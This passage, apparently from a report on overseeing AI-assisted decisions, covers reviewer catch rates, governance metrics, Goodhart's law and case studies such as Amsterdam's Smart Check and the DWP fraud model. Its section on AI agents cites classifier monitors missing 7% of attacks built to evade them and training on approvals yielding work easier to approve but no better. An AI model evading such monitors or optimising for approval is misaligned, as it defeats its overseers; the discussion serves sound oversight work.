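Adding a second independent reviewer can double the work while barely reducing the number of errors. Suppose two people review each of the agency's 400 riskiest files, each catches 60% of the errors, and either can reject a recommendation. Together they catch 84% of the errors, or 59 of 70. But they also reject about 10% of the correct recommendations instead of 5%, which introduces 32 new errors instead of 17. The final decisions contain 73 errors, compared with 75 for one reviewer. Even this estimate is optimistic, because two people who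 have read the same persuasive paragraph from the model may make the same mistake.

A second person could read only the 59 files where the first reviewer rejected the recommendation, which would take much less work and could recover some of the 17 correct recommendations. However, if only disagreeing with the model leads to a check, reviewers will soon learn to agree. The second reader should therefore also get a similar number of randomly chosen accepted files.

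An outside auditor can look for problems that everyone in the office shares. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have been right to do so, but a rate that high is a good reason to check. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit how long overseers serve, so that they are less likely to grow too close to the organisation they oversee.

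The people affected by a decision can also review it. The woman with the insurance payout knows better than any official that she does not have a monthly income of £1,800. If her refusal letter states the income figure the office used, she can spot the error. The EDPS recommends clear ways to appeal and anonymous ways to report errors. Appeals work less well for people who lack the time or confidence to complain.

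### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its user may have to review dozens of actions for one result. Claude Code, for example, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

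Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

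In auto mode, an automated check called a *classifier* reviews each action instead. It blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both human and automated approval would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and the announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that asking a person to approve every step seems hard to defend.

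In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In tests by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements.

People also seem more willing to question plans than commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but 3% of its requests to act. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which studied about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users may reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger, but they can at least read and judge a plan.

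A sensible arrangement would be for a person to approve the plan and limit what the agent may do, while automated checks cover individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, and suggest that people review related changes together once the agent finishes a logical unit of work. They also warn that developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan. The final review therefore has to compare the plan with a log of the agent's actions.

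Some users have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and users with about 750 sessions' experience do so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Blockchain News also reported that experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%.

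The higher rate may mean that experienced users are better at noticing problems. It may also just reflect the change in how they work, since people who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to stop one. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, each prompt set off about ten actions on average. If that also holds here, experienced users interrupt about once every 110 actions. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions they missed, which would require a test like the one with dangerous commands.

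### Keeping the skills that review needs

A break may cure fatigue, but it won't restore a lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent designs wear down the skills that oversight requires. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, an agent's user gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, then falls back on shortcuts such as approving code because it passes its tests. If the developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the new agent's work may be easier to approve but no better. Something similar happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

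The argument is plausible, but parts of it lack direct evidence. The paper reports no experiment of its own and describes the training loop only as a potential one. Much of its evidence on lost skill comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, or from developers' own accounts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within single sessions, so it probably reflects tiredness or habit more than lasting loss of skill.

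One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a document, while someone using an agent has to follow a changing plan and authorise its actions. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising by doing it.

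Better evidence supports keeping the skills. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work. Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, which suggests that an office may not need every reviewer to be a leading expert.

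The usual proposal is regular practice without the AI. The World Economic Forum article compares it to pilots flying without autopilot, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted work. Neither gives evidence on how much practice is enough.

The grants office could start by having each official decide five of their 100 monthly files before opening the model's recommendation. In the bad month, officials working alone would have been wrong about 13% of the time, so these practice decisions alone should not determine an applicant's outcome. The official would then open the recommendation, and a colleague would settle any disagreement. The office could also use the 50 first answers each month to measure how well officials do without the model.

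New officials need more practice than this, because they have no existing skill to maintain. The office could have them assess files without the model for their first few months, with an experienced colleague checking their decisions. This would be slow, but they would learn to read bank statements themselves before using the model's summaries.

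## Choosing governance metrics and setting thresholds

The grants office could easily produce 20 figures a month from its panel, its seeded errors and the officials' practice decisions. To turn any of them into a governance metric, the office has to choose an owner, a threshold and an action. The law offers little help with the threshold, because most rules that require monitoring or human oversight don't specify how good either has to be.

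### What the rules require

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

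These duties were due to apply to systems like this one in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a minimum catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out, however, that the provider must document the accuracy it expects, including for specific groups of people. A deployer could use that figure as a first threshold for the model, but it would still have no threshold for its reviewers.

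Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court didn't give a percentage for "strongly", so an office whose officials accept 98% of recommendations can't tell from the ruling whether its decisions count as automated.

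In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) directs federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 (2025) to apply minimum practices to "high-impact AI". Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven, including ongoing monitoring with periodic human review, training for operators, and human oversight in proportion to the risk. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must pause or stop any high-impact system that does not comply, unless they grant a waiver and publish the reason, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains.

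Much therefore depends on which systems count as high-impact and who can grant a waiver. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A private employer that relied on a similar tool in New York City could need a bias audit every year. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

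US bank regulators came closer than most to explaining how to interpret a metric. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). It told banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track how the overrides turned out. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a likely sign that the model needed rebuilding, but it gave no number for "frequent".

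The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops the passage on overrides and the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year. It lets each bank set its own performance thresholds. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and that the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which the grants office uses.

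OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners published in November, covers generative AI. Following a presidential order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for ordinary AI. It suggests judging risk by the consequences of a failure and the system's power to act, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that drafts internal notes. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may adjust their metrics and thresholds to those consequences, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

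NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) are widely used and voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI that organisations can be certified against. Under both documents, an organisation should decide what to measure and respond to the results, but neither defines an acceptable result.

This restraint is reasonable because no single number could suit every use. A 5% error rate would be excellent for film recommendations but alarming for drug doses. The drawback is that an organisation can set its threshold at whatever it already achieves, and an inspector has no required figure to hold it to.

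### Why automation bias is hard to prove

The AI Act names automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the reference would be hard to enforce. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. They reject that reading because the same article requires oversight to be effective. But the provider controls only the system's design and instructions, while the deployer controls workload and much of the training, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should have a similar duty wherever they control the causes, though this is their interpretation and not the Act's wording.

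It is also hard to prove that an official deferred to the model, because a single decision, such as the refusal of the woman with the insurance payout, rarely shows this. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Psychologists might one day develop a standard test for automation bias, but they still disagree about how well the best-known test for unconscious bias predicts what people do.

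Sometimes the parties disagree about what the right outcome was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 0.75. The employer may still consider this fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on ratios. The sample is also so small that picking one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony about the conditions in which reviewers worked is, for now, the only workable proof.

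Seeded errors could provide some of the missing evidence. If officials caught only 20 of 50 in the quarter when the woman applied, an expert could cite repeated observations of the same process, though these would not prove what happened in her case. The results would also be evidence against the office, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to run the test. Regulators could remove the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as worse than a poor result.

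### Eight metrics for the grants office

The thresholds here are for an office with 1,000 applications a month.

| Metric | Formula | Owner | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error rate for self-employed applicants | wrong recommendations / recommendations the panel checked | Head of grants | Above 10% over three months | Officials assess these applicants without the model |
| Seeded-error catch rate | seeded errors rejected / seeded errors planted | Review manager | Fewer than 25 of 50 in a quarter | Change the screen, workload or training, then retest |
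| Override rate | recommendations rejected / all recommendations | Review manager | Below 4.5% or above 9% in a month | Check the catch rate and the model's error rate |
| Overrides that were right | rejections the panel agrees with / rejections it rechecks | Review manager | Below 1 in 6 for "refuse" recommendations, or 5 in 6 for "approve" | A second official confirms overrides of that kind |
| Impact ratio | group's approval rate / approval rate of the most approved group | Equality officer | Below 0.8, or a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, over six months | Measure the model's and the officials' parts in the gap |
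| Appeals upheld | successful appeals / appeals decided | Complaints manager | Above 30%, or two with the same cause | Search the log for the same mistake in other files |
| Share of cases monitored | files the panel decided afresh / all files | Chief executive | Below 10% in a month | Restore the panel's hours or narrow the model's role |
| Time from fault to detection | date the office confirmed the fault − date of the first affected file | Head of IT | Over 60 days | Check more files or add an automatic check |

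The owner of a metric should be able to carry out the action, but someone else should preferably do the measuring. The FDIC text called for people with no stake in the result to test a bank's models, and said that a challenge works only if the challenger has the incentive, competence and influence to make it. In the grants office, the panel measures the model's error rate and the head of grants decides what happens next.

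The time from fault to detection covers only the faults that the office found. An office that never checks has no slow detections to report, and finding a two-year-old fault makes the figure much worse even though the discovery is useful. The chief executive should therefore read this metric alongside the share of cases monitored.

### Where the thresholds come from

Some thresholds follow from the harm each mistake does. Suppose the office decides that a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant. An official who overturns a "refuse" recommendation prevents five units of harm if the model was wrong and causes one if it was right. These overrides do more good than harm as long as more than one in six are right. Overturning an "approve" recommendation prevents one unit of harm if the model was wrong and causes five if it was right, so more than five in six of those overrides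 have to be right.

Counting the two kinds of override separately also guards against a problem the FDIC text describes, that people are less likely to challenge a model when its output suits them. When the grants budget is nearly spent, officials may question approvals closely and let refusals through, yet the combined override rate could stay the same.

Other thresholds have to allow for chance, so the target and the trigger for action should be different numbers. Suppose the office wants officials to catch 60% of seeded errors and tests them with 50 each quarter. If it acts whenever they catch fewer than 30, officials who really do catch 60% on average will trigger action in 44% of quarters by chance. If it acts only when they catch fewer than 25, those officials will trigger action in about 6% of quarters, while officials who catch 40% on average will still trigger it in 90%.

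The office sets the range for the override rate from its own history. In a normal month officials reject about 6.8% of recommendations, and chance alone moves the figure by about 0.8 points in either direction. A range of 4.5% to 9% gives few false alarms, but it would not have triggered a check in the bad month, when the model made twice as many errors as usual and the override rate was 8.5%. A narrower range would catch more such months but also give more false alarms, so the override rate is a weak alarm whatever range the office chooses.

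The 30% figure for appeals is a guess that the office should revise after a year. The 60 days allow about six weeks for the running score to detect a doubling of the error rate, and two more weeks to confirm the cause. For rare and serious faults, such as a leak of an applicant's details, the sensible threshold is a single case.

The office should write all this down before the results arrive. OpenAI had no rule to follow when testers had doubts about its GPT-4o update. An owner may have good grounds for not acting, and the office could then adopt the federal practice of publishing the waiver and the reason for it.

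### What a low override rate means

Officials rarely override a good model because there is little to override. Inattentive officials rarely override any model. The table shows two offices with 1,000 recommendations each:

| | Good model, attentive officials | Poor model, inattentive officials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 | 11 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 | 9 |
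| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Errors in final decisions | 10 | 98 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | about 38 | about 6 |

The second metric is the seeded-error catch rate. It depends on the officials and hardly at all on how often the model is wrong, so it immediately distinguishes the two offices.

It can also give a rough estimate of the model's errors. If the panel rechecks the 20 rejected files in each office, it will find that 15 of the rejections were right in the first and 11 in the second. Dividing by the catch rate gives the number of wrong recommendations there must have been:

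wrong recommendations ≈ right overrides / catch rate

For the first office this is 15/0.75, or 20. For the second it is 11/0.12, or about 92, which is close to the true 100. With only 50 seeded errors, the second estimate could range from about 50 to 200, but even 50 is well above the first office's 20. The estimate will be too low if officials catch seeded errors more easily than real ones, as airport screeners do.

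The 2011 bank guidance treated a high override rate as a sign of a faulty model. It often is, but it can also mean that officials have lost trust in a sound model after a bad story in the local newspaper. The share of overrides that were right helps distinguish the two cases, since it will be high if the model is at fault and low if the officials are overreacting.

### When a measure becomes a target

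In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

If the head of grants, worried by an override rate of 2%, tells officials to reject at least 5% of recommendations, they will have to reject 30 more each month. If they choose these roughly at random and the model is right 95% of the time, they will reject about 28 correct recommendations and catch one or two errors. The office will then have an override rate typical of attentive reviewers, but it will make about 27 more mistakes a month.

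Thresholds can encourage people to distort results so that they just meet the target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes English ambulance services that had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspicious number of response times just under that limit. If the grants office required at least four minutes of review per file, its log could similarly fill up with reviews lasting just over four minutes.

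When money is short, an office will also be tempted to keep the metrics that come free with its software and drop those that show whether decisions are right. The override rate takes one database query, while the panel's sample takes 100 hours a month. Without the metrics it dropped, the office could still truthfully report that a person reviewed 100% of decisions, but it wouldn't know how many were right.

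Two disputes in American health insurance show what easily collected figures can and cannot prove. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported, based on internal documents, that the insurer's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the refusals in batches.

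Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the process took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients have sued, and their allegations about the process go beyond what the review times can establish.

If the reported times are right, they are strong evidence that doctors didn't read the files individually, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But they don't show how many refusals were wrong. If the list of accepted diagnoses was sound, most of the refusals could have been correct even if no one read the files. An independent reviewer would have to decide a random sample of the claims again to estimate how many were wrong.

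The second dispute concerns UnitedHealth and a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off older patients' care. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, which the plaintiffs present as the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit and denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow the government's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others, including breach of contract, to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

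Even if both figures are accurate, the 90% covers only the refusals that patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. We can't infer from those appeals how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are likely to be those with the strongest cases or the most help. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) found that, across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. Such a high reversal rate across the market is worrying, but it also means that we can learn little about nH Predict from a figure near 90%.

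Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the algorithm set a target for staff to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length it predicted. If so, agreement with the model had become the target, and staff who met it would have had a high agreement rate whether or not the predictions were right.

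An office can make its metrics harder to distort by pairing each one with another that gets worse when people game the first. For example, it can track the override rate alongside the share of overrides that were right. It can also avoid tying pay or discipline to any single figure. People can still distort metrics despite these steps, so the panel still has to read files.

### Whether tracking metrics improves results

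The evidence companies cite most often comes from surveys of their own managers. McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025) found that, of 12 management practices, tracking well-defined performance indicators for generative AI had the strongest link with reported profit, though fewer than one in five respondents said their organisations did it. In a 2025 survey of senior executives by the accounting firm EY, companies that monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

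These are correlations between two sets of managers' answers. A company that makes money from AI can afford to monitor it, and a well-run company probably does both. McKinsey and EY also sell advice on managing AI. The outcomes are profit, revenue and cost, so even if the link were causal, the surveys would reveal little about wrongful refusals, which would save an insurer money.

Public services provide better evidence that targets change behaviour. In the early 2000s, England published hospitals' performance against waiting-time targets and threatened the jobs of managers who missed them, while Scotland did not. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the two countries and found that the policy reduced long waits in England. But a hospital can measure waits from its own records, whereas the grants office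 has to plant errors or redo files to learn whether its officials are reviewing well. The ambulance records come from the same period and system of targets, so real improvement and distorted figures can occur under the same system.

The closest evidence from randomised trials comes from medicine, where researchers have often tested the effect of giving professionals figures on their own work. Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012) reviewed 140 such trials in *Audit and Feedback*. The typical gain was 4.3 percentage points in how often professionals followed the recommended practice, and a quarter of the results showed a gain of half a point or less. Feedback seemed to work better when initial performance was poor, when it came from a supervisor or colleague, when it was repeated, and when it included explicit targets and an action plan. The finding about targets and plans supports giving every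 metric a threshold and an action, but it rests on comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways.

None of those trials involved reviewing AI. If officials responded as the doctors and nurses did, telling them their catch rate would raise it from 40% to about 44%, and they would catch roughly two more of the 50 wrong recommendations each month.

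## Responding to failures and restoring trust

Feedback might help the grants officials catch two more wrong recommendations a month, but a new fault in the model could easily add 50. The office then has to deal with both the model and the applicants it has already refused.

### From alarm to restart

Take the earlier alarm, when the panel found that the model had counted a one-off payment as income in 11 of 200 files sampled over two months. The office could divide up the response like this:

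| Step | Who acts | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | Panel | How long this may take, and what happens to new refusals meanwhile |
| Limit or stop the model | Head of grants, or the supervisor on duty | How to work without the model, and who is trained to do it |
| Find the cause | Head of IT, with the provider | The provider's duty to report changes and keep the previous version |
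| Reopen past decisions | Officials who did not decide the case before | Searchable logs and money for late grants |
| Tell the people affected | Complaints manager | What the letter will say and how soon it will go out |
| Decide whether to resume | Chief executive, on the panel's evidence | The test that the repaired model has to pass |

The office sometimes has to reverse the first two steps. If the model has put one applicant's details in another's letter, the office should stop the model at once and confirm the fault afterwards. Misread payments are less urgent, but waiting still does harm. Eleven misread files in 200 is 5.5%, or about 55 files a month. If officials accept 60% of wrong recommendations, each month of delay leads to about 33 wrongful refusals. Until the office knows the cause, a second official could check every refusal that involves a one-off payment.

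Stopping the model altogether can also do harm. Even in the office's bad month, officials would have made more errors without the model than with it. The office could withdraw it only from files with one-off payments, which would deal with this fault and keep the model's help elsewhere. It could also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only if the provider still offers one.

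Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the model without asking permission. An unnecessary stop may slow work for a few days, but hundreds of faulty recommendations may get through while a supervisor waits for a committee. Restarting the model should be harder, and someone whose targets depend on it should not make that decision. If nobody inside an organisation will stop a harmful system, a court may have to. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) lists several such cases, including SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court halted on human rights grounds.

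Reopening old decisions may take longer than repairing the model. Over the two months, the model would have misread about 110 files, and officials would have accepted its recommendations on about 66 of them. Most of these applicants probably won't appeal, so the office should search its log for refused applications with a one-off payment and decide them again. If the search finds 300 files and each takes 20 minutes, the review will take 100 hours. The reviewing officials should not see the model's reasons, because these misled their colleagues.

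The woman with the insurance payout should then get her grant and a letter explaining that the office wrongly counted £1,800 as monthly income. The letter should also explain how to claim for any resulting losses, such as late-rent charges. Blaming "a computer error" would be misleading, since an official made the decision.

Before the model returns to use, the panel should test the repaired version on the files it misread and on new ones, without showing officials its recommendations. Even if the model reads 100 new one-off payments correctly, it could still misread up to 3% of such payments, so the office should first use it on a small share of files. In Amsterdam, a model passed a similar test but still failed on live applications.

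### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam meant Smart Check to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation can delay payments, and investigators may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. It had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles.

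The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
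| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second measure suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest bias against non-Dutch ones. As in the grants office, the measures conflict because the groups differ in how often they warranted investigation. By the city's labels, the rate was about 47% for the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% for the non-Dutch ones, though the labels came from past investigations and may themselves be biased. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the second focused too narrowly on efficiency.

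In 2022 the city ran the model on 11 months of earlier applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

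The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not warranted investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also differed more between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

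In a live pilot in 2023, the model assessed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which was the same direction of bias as the caseworkers had shown.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot didn't allow a direct comparison of the model's bias with the caseworkers' bias, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. But the Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register may explain the difference, since it describes an employee checking the model's label afterwards rather than screening applications independently.

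The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the extra flags, and Lighthouse Reports used counts that the city supplied, so the Lighthouse account is probably right.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a relative difference of 22% or more would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The city would have needed about four times as many applications to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

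In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The pilot's manager had wanted another year of testing. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had called for the project to be stopped in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000 on the system, which it had once hoped would save €2.4 million a year.

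Amsterdam decided beforehand what the pilot had to achieve and measured the live results, and someone with the authority to stop the project did so. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. It had not required certainty that they did not discriminate, and they would have failed that test too. By mid-2025, it had postponed a promised report on their biases several times. An office that withdraws a model should measure whatever replaces it in the same way.

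### A British fraud model that stayed in use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found larger gaps than Amsterdam found in its pilot, but kept its model. New claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct. It counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group:

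| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and referrals were correct about equally often for both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to face a needless check, which is the measure Amsterdam chose. The model treated the two groups almost equally on the measure Amsterdam rejected, the share of referrals that were wrong. People aged 55 to 65 did badly on both measures.

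The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and gave several reasons for continuing to use the model. An employee makes every decision without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model referred the request. When the employee approves a referred request, the median delay is one day. The model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random check, and checking everyone would burden all claimants. The department also promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps.

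Some of these are good reasons. Hiding the score should reduce automation bias, and a day's delay is much less harmful than a home visit, so a larger gap may be tolerable. But the median covers only approved requests, so it leaves out legitimate claimants whom employees refused. If an employee wrongly refuses an advance, the department counts the referral as correct, so its figures can't measure how well the human safeguard works.

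The benefits are also uncertain. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department's top official said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years and had led to the rejection of about 7,000 requests. The department may have prevented more fraud indirectly, but it has no formal programme of random checks to measure how much remains.

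The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also could not test for bias by race or sex, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination".

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department had shown the IMA, partly through classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. On its own, this is weak reassurance, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either, and its first version was still biased against people with non-Western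 nationalities.

DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the department retrains the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, but it doesn't specify how large a disparity would make the department stop using the model. Amsterdam doesn't seem to have set a maximum gap either. It stopped a model on doubtful evidence of bias, while DWP kept one despite statistically significant gaps. An organisation can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a gap it will accept and how many cases it needs to measure that gap.

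The department is now testing another AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review. It has again said that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### How trust falls and recovers

Trust falls quickly after an error and often doesn't fully recover, even once the system is stable again, according to earlier research summarised in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In a classic experiment, *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when a pump developed a fault and recovered only gradually.

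People may forgive a machine less readily than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

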